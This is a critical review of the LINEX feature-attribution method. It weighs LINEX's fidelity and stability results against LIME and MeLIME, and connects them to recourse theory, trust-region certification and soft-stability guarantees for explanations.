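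The largest loss of accuracy came on Fashion-MNIST, where LINEX's infidelity was 0.100 and MeLIME's was 0.001. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that MeLIME may be overfitting, or fitting the quirks of its sample rather than the model's general behaviour. They point out that the two methods score nearly the same on generalized infidelity.

This is plausible because MeLIME fitted 784 coefficients, one per pixel, to 500 pictures with only a light penalty. A linear model with more coefficients than data points can usually fit every point almost exactly, whatever the black-box model does. But MeLIME had more pixels on CIFAR10, and its infidelity there was 0.100, so this can't be the whole reason. MeLIME also remained slightly ahead of LINEX on generalized infidelity. Since the outputs are probabilities, average errors of 0.28 and 0.30 mean that neither method's explanations carry over well to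 neighbouring pictures.

Dhurandhar and his colleagues also looked at the pictures on which LINEX's infidelity was highest, and found that it still highlighted sleeves, collars and bag handles, some of which MeLIME missed. People would certainly use such features to recognise clothing, but that doesn't show whether the network uses them, which is what fidelity is supposed to measure.

A second experiment tests this more directly. Dhurandhar and his coauthors set the pixels with the largest coefficients to the background value and ran the altered picture through the network again. Removing LINEX's pixels changed the predicted probability much more than removing MeLIME's did, and changed the predicted class more often.

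This is better evidence, but the replacement value probably favours LINEX. Painting a pixel in the background colour changes nothing if it was already background. LINEX's attributions resemble the clothing much more closely than MeLIME's, so more of its top pixels should lie on the garment, where erasing them damages the picture. The paper reports no control that erases the same number of garment pixels at random, which would have shown how much of the effect comes from this.

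They also report cases where LINEX did worse than MeLIME. In six pictures that appear to lie near the boundary between two classes, they erased the top 15% of pixels chosen by each method. Erasing MeLIME's pixels changed the predicted class every time, while erasing LINEX's never did. For example, three sneakers were classified as sandals after MeLIME's erasures opened up the area around the heel. They acknowledge that LINEX may ignore sensitive features near a boundary, but they consider such cases rare because LINEX did better over the whole test. Such cases may be rare among pictures of clothing, but in lending they would include every applicant who just missed the threshold.

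### How far to trust the gain on IRIS

The IRIS explanations used ten perturbations each, while the LIME software draws 5,000 by default for tabular data. With only ten, LIME was bound to be unstable. LINEX kept its lead in stability in the supplement's tests with up to 50 perturbations, but that is still a hundredth of the default.

The choice of kernel widths probably made LIME look worse too. On IRIS the five widths ran from 0.1 to 1.5, and only the last is LIME's usual setting. The standard error of 0.132 on LIME's inconsistency score implies a standard deviation of about 0.30 between widths, almost as large as the average score of 0.319. According to the supplement, stability generally improves or stays level as the kernel widens. LIME was therefore probably much more consistent at its usual width than on average across the five.

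Coefficient inconsistency also depends on the size of the attributions. Halving every attribution halves the score, even if the explanations disagree as much as before. By Theorem 1, LINEX chooses the smaller of two fits or zero, so some of its advantage must come from shrinking the attributions. The paper doesn't report the average size of the attributions, but it includes 27 film reviews with both methods' attributions, and LINEX's largest attribution is smaller than MeLIME's in every one.

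This shrinkage may improve scores more on IRIS than on most datasets. The explanations are for the probability that a flower belongs to the species setosa, which is easy to tell from the other two. For most flowers, the forest's probability should be close to 0 or 1 and barely change nearby. An explainer that gave every feature an attribution of zero and repeated the model's output would then do very well on both fidelity metrics and have zero coefficient inconsistency.

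However, shrinkage can't account for all of the gain, because LINEX also improved on the other two metrics, which don't change when every attribution is multiplied by the same positive number. Its unidirectionality of 0.802 corresponds to about 90% of signs agreeing with the majority, compared with 82% for LIME. But if zeros count as agreement, LINEX can raise this score just by dropping features.

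### Neighbours, averages and medians

Dhurandhar and colleagues measured coefficient inconsistency and unidirectionality by comparing explanations of neighbouring cases. They report no reruns of LINEX on the same case, so the improvement could come from less sampling noise or from smoothing over real differences between cases. Generalized infidelity helps a little to distinguish these possibilities, because an explanation that wrongly ignored real differences should predict its neighbours' outputs badly. It improved together with stability on IRIS and CIFAR10, which is the most encouraging pattern in the results, but got worse on Fashion-MNIST.

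Class-attribution consistency is harder to defend. An explainer that never queried the model and returned the average picture of each class would score a perfect 1. A faithful explainer could score badly, because the model may depend on what is absent from an image. For example, a sandal differs from a sneaker partly in the gap around the heel, where the pixels are dark. LINEX's score of 0.649 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.327 for MeLIME, therefore shows that its attributions look more like the clothes, but not necessarily that they better reflect how the network recognises them.

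The film reviews raise a similar problem. The authors note that LINEX ranks "masterpiece", "moving" and "audacious" as the most important words in three positive reviews, where MeLIME ranks "kind", "unexpected" and "spare" highest. LINEX's choices sound better, but in the second review it gave "moving" an attribution of 0.538 and "in" almost the same, 0.501. The black-box model is a naive Bayes classifier, which has a readable weight for every word. The authors could have checked both methods' explanations against those weights, but they report no such check.

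It is also unclear which part of LINEX produces the gain. In theory, LINEX with five environments amounts to taking a median, and the authors tested a version of smoothed LIME on IRIS that also takes a median. It did worse on infidelity than the usual version, which takes an average, and about the same on the other metrics. They write that this doesn't change their conclusions. But if the theory described these experiments, median-smoothed LIME and LINEX should have scored alike. Something the theorem leaves out must explain the difference, perhaps chance correlations among so few points or the sparsity limit.

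LINEX requires unanimous signs only when there are two environments, yet its scores varied relatively little between two and five environments in the paper's experiments. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that dropping features with conflicting signs drives the improvement. A simple control would be to apply the rule from Theorem 1 by hand and see whether it does as well as LINEX.

### A trial on suspicious invoices

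Dhurandhar and colleagues also tried LINEX at a large financial institution, on a fraud-detection model with about 91% accuracy. The model's inputs included the vendor's name and address, the invoice amount and a country perception index, on which a low score means high risk. They used LINEX to explain why the model had classified invoices as fraudulent. Experts judged that the attributions made sense, especially their signs, in 913 of 1,000 cases.

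For the country index, LINEX gave a negative attribution in most cases, as the experts would expect, while LIME gave a positive one in many. This is the closest the trial comes to comparing the two methods. The paper doesn't report how many of LIME's explanations were sensible, so LINEX's 913 could be a large improvement or none. It also doesn't report how many experts took part or whether they knew which method had produced an explanation.

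The trial also measures agreement with experts, which is different from fidelity to the model. The institution wanted to reduce false alarms. When the model flags an honest invoice, its reason may well be bad, and a faithful explanation should then look wrong to an expert. An explainer that made every decision look sensible would hide those errors. Reporting the experts' judgements separately for correct and mistaken flags would have been more informative.

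LINEX's developers produced all of these results. Limited searches found no independent tests of LINEX, public code or reviews of the paper, though some may exist.

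## Does a stable explanation deserve more trust, and can people act on it?

Dhurandhar and colleagues want explanations for people who have to act on them. One of their examples is a doctor using a model that classifies a scan as showing cancer. The doctor is responsible for the diagnosis, so they need to know the reason for the classification. Another example is the pair of similar loan applicants, one of whom is told to earn more and the other to earn less.

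These examples require different kinds of stability. Suppose the doctor runs an explainer twice on the same scan and it highlights different patches each time. Neither the scan nor the model has changed, so the difference must come from the explainer, and the doctor cannot tell which picture to believe. An explainer this inconsistent doesn't deserve much trust. The loan example compares two people, so different explanations are a weaker reason for distrust, because the model may really treat them differently, as in Amoukou and Brunel's threshold example.

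### Who values stability?

As evidence that people care about stability, the LINEX paper cites two surveys that Dhurandhar helped run. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers to rate twelve qualities of an explanation on a five-point scale, including stability, defined as consistency across similar cases. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as medical diagnosis or loan decisions, and rated the qualities separately for each use of an explanation. The crowd workers, selected because they owned financial assets, considered only one application, an investment adviser, and first had to pass a short training task on the meaning of the qualities.

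| Use of the explanation | Stability's rank among 12 qualities | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about a domain | 1 | 4.27 |
| Improving a model (experts only) | 2 | 4.27 |
| Adjusting how a system behaves | 5 | 4.09 |
| Assessing what a model can do | 5 | 4.06 |
| Auditing a model | 5 | 3.97 |
| Supporting a decision | 7 | 3.88 |

The doctor's case is decision support, where stability ranked lowest. Participants cared more about whether the explanation showed the model's uncertainty, made its own limits clear and was faithful to the model. None of the six uses was recourse, so nobody rated stability from the position of a rejected applicant.

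The differences are also small, with only 0.39 points between stability's highest and lowest ratings. Liao and colleagues warn that their samples were small and that opinions may not match behaviour. No participant made a diagnosis or an investment with a stable explanation and then with an unstable one.

The ranking does fit an argument that Liao and colleagues take from earlier work, including a paper by Leif Hancox-Li. They argue that stability matters when the goal is to learn about patterns in the world as well as about the model. So a researcher who wants to know which signs of cancer recur across many scans has more reason to want stability between cases than a doctor who wants to know why the model flagged a particular scan.

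### A conflict between stability and recourse

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some models, no attribution method can both vary continuously with the input and always point towards available recourse, such as a change the loan applicant could make to get approved.

They start with a person whose features are $x$ and who can move a distance of at most $\delta$. The person's utility from moving to $y$ is $u_f(x,y)$, for example the rise in a credit score, $f(y)-f(x)$. They need a utility of at least $\tau$. The points that are both within reach and good enough form the set

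$$T(x)=\{\,y:\lVert x-y\rVert\le\delta,\;u_f(x,y)\ge\tau\,\}.$$

The full definition can also exclude changes that people cannot make, such as becoming younger. An attribution method $\varphi_f$ is recourse sensitive if, for every $x$ where $T(x)$ is not empty,

$$\varphi_f(x)=\alpha\,(y-x)\quad\text{for some }\alpha>0\text{ and some }y\in T(x).$$

The standard requires that someone who moves far enough in the direction of the attributions will reach a point that helps them. It is lenient because any helpful direction will do, the attributions can have any overall size, and the method may return anything when no recourse exists.

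The theorem covers utilities that depend only on the model's outputs before and after the change. It assumes that some change in output would satisfy the person, that an unchanged output would not, and that the inputs include a line segment longer than $\delta$ along which people may move. Under these conditions, there is a continuous model $f$ for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

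The case $f(x)=x^2$ shows why. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least $\tau>0$, and $\delta^2\ge\tau$. Moving right by the full distance raises the output by $2x\delta+\delta^2$, which is enough if $x\ge -c$, where

$$c=\frac{\delta^2-\tau}{2\delta}.$$

Because the curve is convex, if the full move to the right fails, every shorter one does too. By symmetry, moving left is enough if $x\le c$. The proof then takes three steps.

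1. Below $-c$ only a move to the left helps, so the attribution must be negative. Above $c$ only a move to the right helps, so it must be positive.
2. If the attribution varies continuously, it must equal zero somewhere between $-c$ and $c$.
3. Recourse is available everywhere in that interval, and an attribution of zero points nowhere. The method therefore fails to be recourse sensitive.

Fokkema and colleagues also found this kind of failure in practice. They imagined an automatic check that accepts a profile picture if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. For one rejected picture, LIME gave every pixel a value of zero with its default way of dividing the image. When the researchers separated the person from the background by hand, LIME gave every pixel the same large positive value. Brightening every pixel equally does not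 change the contrast. Darkening the background could have got the picture accepted, but neither explanation showed this.

### What LINEX does at the bottom of the curve

Neither paper applies the theorem to LINEX, but we can work through the parabola case. For somebody at $x=0$, a move in either direction raises the output. LINEX draws perturbations on both sides of zero, where the slopes cancel on average. The slopes fitted in its two bootstrap environments are therefore small, and their signs depend on the draw. With roughly normal errors, the signs would differ in about a third of runs, and LINEX would return zero. Another third would give a positive attribution and the rest a negative one.

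The nonzero answers happen to be useful because both directions help, but a person who runs LINEX twice may see the advice reverse. More perturbations would shrink the attribution towards zero and make it more stable. If the environments covered opposite sides of zero, LINEX would return zero every time, which would correctly detect the reversal but give the person no advice.

Dhurandhar and colleagues call unidirectionality "somewhat of a necessity" for recourse but add that it may not be sufficient, and they do not claim that their method guarantees recourse. The parabola suggests that even "necessity" is too strong. If $\delta$ and $\tau$ are both 1, a person at −0.01 can reach the target only by moving left, and a person at 0.01 only by moving right. Giving both people attributions with the same sign would misdirect one of them.

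Their better defence is that when the direction of an effect is uncertain, leaving the feature out may be safer than advising someone to change it in the wrong direction, especially if the change is expensive. But that person still gets no useful advice about the feature.

The theorem also applies only to some models. If a higher salary never lowers the score, only one direction can help, so there is no conflict over salary. Fokkema and colleagues show that recourse and continuity are compatible for linear classifiers, and more generally when the inputs that get the preferred decision form a convex set. They expect the two to conflict in most models used in practice, including decision trees and neural networks. The conflict may affect few people in any one model, but everybody close to a point where the best direction switches has a near neighbour who needs different advice.

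Fokkema and colleagues suggest getting around this problem by reporting a set of directions instead of a single one. At the bottom of the parabola the set would contain both left and right, and further out only one of them. LINEX could come closer to this if its environments covered different regions. It would then have one fit with a negative slope and one with a positive slope, and could show both instead of letting them cancel.

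### From a direction to a change

An applicant also needs to know how much to change. Suppose a score has to rise by 4 percentage points, and the two environments give slopes of 2 and 4 points per €1,000 of salary. LINEX reports the smaller slope, which implies a raise of €2,000, while averaging the slopes implies about €1,330. The €2,000 raise is more likely to be enough, but it may be more than the applicant needs.

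Salaries also rarely change alone. Someone who takes a better-paid job starts again at zero years with their employer, which may lower the score. Fokkema and colleagues describe research that uses a causal model to predict how an action will change several features together. LINEX's standard perturbations change each feature independently, so its attributions contain no information about these combined changes.

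The LINEX paper presents unidirectionality as its measure of "goodness for recourse". None of its experiments changes a person's features in the directions given by the attributions and then reruns the model to get a new decision. Doing so would test recourse more directly and require only a few extra queries.

### Stable explanations can be false

Stability means little without fidelity. An explainer that gave every loan applicant the attributions +1 for salary and −1 for debt, without ever querying the model, would have a coefficient inconsistency of zero and a perfect unidirectionality of 1. The inflexible surrogates likewise scored well on stability but badly on $R^2$. Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge that LINEX, like any method that explains a trained model from outside, is not guaranteed to reflect the model's true reasoning.

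Good average fidelity is not enough either, because an explanation can fit the neighbourhood well and still give the wrong output for the case it explains, as Koriche, Lagniez and Tran point out in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026). For the parabola, if the perturbations around zero have variance 1, the line with the lowest average squared error is flat at a height of 1, but the model's output at zero is 0. Forcing the line through the correct point raises the average squared error from 2 to 3.

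Koriche and colleagues require an explanation to match the model's output at the input being explained, which they call anchoring, and they also limit the number of features. In their tests, LIME systematically failed to match that output. Its average error was sometimes lower than that of their own explanations, which they attribute to LIME not having to meet the anchoring requirement.

They also propose a different measure of quality, relevance error. Inputs with the same weighted sum of features as the original are indistinguishable from it under the explanation, and relevance error measures how much the model's outputs for these inputs differ from its output for the original. For the artificial inputs they study, relevance error is at most $(1+e^{-s})^k$ times the average fidelity error, where $k$ is the number of features in the explanation and $s$ sets how tightly the inputs cluster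 around the original. With five features, the factor is about 4.8 for $s=1$ and 1.3 for $s=3$. Both of their methods had lower relevance error than LIME.

LINEX does not require anchoring, and its infidelity scores measure the resulting gap. Anchoring would remove the gap but would not solve the recourse problem, because the anchored line at the bottom of the parabola is still flat.

### How far does an explanation reach?

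A year after LINEX appeared at NeurIPS, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) took a different approach to stability in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*. They keep an existing explanation fixed and look for the largest box around the input where its fidelity at every point should be at least some threshold, such as 0.75. They define fidelity at a point as 1 minus the absolute difference between the model's output and the explanation's. In the loan example, the box might contain everybody whose features all lie within a certain distance of the applicant's.

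A box contains infinitely many points, so the method, Ecertify, has to sample.

1. It chooses a box and queries the model at up to $Q$ points inside it.
2. If every sampled point meets the threshold, it certifies the box and tries a larger one. It then samples only the part outside the box that it has already certified.
3. If any point fails, it tries a size between the failed box and the last certified one.
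4. After a fixed number of attempts, ten in the experiments, it returns the largest certified box.

The simplest version samples points uniformly. Another queries mostly around the points where fidelity has been lowest so far, which helps when there are thousands of features.

The guarantee concerns the worst point in the box. Let $m$ be the true lowest fidelity and $\hat m$ the lowest among the sampled points. For uniform sampling of one region,

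$$P(\hat m-m\le\varepsilon)\;\ge\;1-e^{-Q\,F(m+\varepsilon)},$$

where $F(m+\varepsilon)$ is the share of the region with fidelity no higher than $m+\varepsilon$. Each query misses that share with probability $1-F$, and the chance that all $Q$ queries miss it is at most $e^{-QF}$. If the share is one in a thousand, 1,000 queries find it with a probability of at least 63%, and 10,000 queries with more than 99.99%. A box whose worst fidelity falls short of the threshold by more than $\varepsilon$ is therefore unlikely to pass.

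In practice nobody knows $F$, so Dhurandhar and his coauthors estimate it from the sampled fidelities, using the observed minimum or the threshold as $m$. If the model behaves differently in a small region that every query missed, both the certificate and the estimate of $F$ could be wrong.

They tested whether the boxes also predict stability, using LIME on HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit. They certified explanations for 22 applicants and compared each with fresh explanations for other applicants. On average, 85% of the top five features matched for applicants inside the box, compared with 77% for randomly chosen applicants outside it. The rank correlations were 0.74 inside the box and 0.61 outside.

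The difference is real but modest, at 0.4 of a feature out of five. Applicants inside a box are likely to be closer to its centre than random applicants, and closer cases would tend to have more similar explanations anyway. Comparing them with applicants outside the box at the same distance from its centre would show how much the certificate adds.

Ecertify can also expose the failure that Koriche and colleagues describe. For one HELOC applicant, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the applicant's own features, so no box could pass. A box did pass for SHAP, whose attributions add up to the prediction.

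A certificate still doesn't show whether an explanation is useful. At the bottom of the parabola, an explanation that predicts 0 everywhere would pass a threshold of 0.75 from −0.5 to 0.5, but offer no recourse to anyone in that range. Dhurandhar and colleagues write that trust regions could aid recourse, but the benefits they demonstrate are others, such as reusing explanations and comparing explainers. They also suggest designing explainers that stay faithful and make the certified region as large as possible. This would be a more direct target than agreement between resampled neighbourhoods, because it depends on how well an explanation matches the model at nearby inputs.

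### Certifying the selected features

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use "stability" differently, to mean that a prediction holds when more of the input is revealed. They turn an explanation into a selection, such as the quarter of a photograph's patches with the largest attributions, then hide the rest and record the model's prediction. Next, they reveal a few more patches at random and check whether the prediction changes. In one photograph, the model correctly predicted a loggerhead sea turtle from LIME's selection alone, but revealing three more patches changed the prediction to a coral reef.

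Their soft stability rate is the probability that the prediction survives when up to $r$ randomly chosen features join the selection. To estimate it within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\eta$, they need

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. For an error of 10 percentage points and 90% confidence, 150 are enough. This number does not depend on the model or the number of features, because the rate is an average. Ecertify looks for the worst point, so its guarantee depends on how rare bad points are.

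| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability tests in the LINEX paper | The input | The explainer | Whether new attributions resemble the old ones |
| Ecertify | The input | The explanation | Whether the explanation still matches the model |
| Soft stability | The set of visible features | The input | Whether the model's prediction stays the same |

Jin and colleagues compared explainers on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches. LIME and SHAP had higher soft stability than two methods based on the model's gradients, and all four scored higher than a random selection. The differences were less clear for a language model that classified tweets.

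LIME's good result is compatible with its poor scores for agreement between runs, because two runs could select different patches that are each enough to keep the prediction steady. Soft stability is useful to the doctor because it measures whether the highlighted part of the scan still supports the model's prediction when more of the scan becomes visible. It is less useful to the loan applicant, because turning attributions into a selection discards their signs, which would indicate whether to raise or lower a feature.
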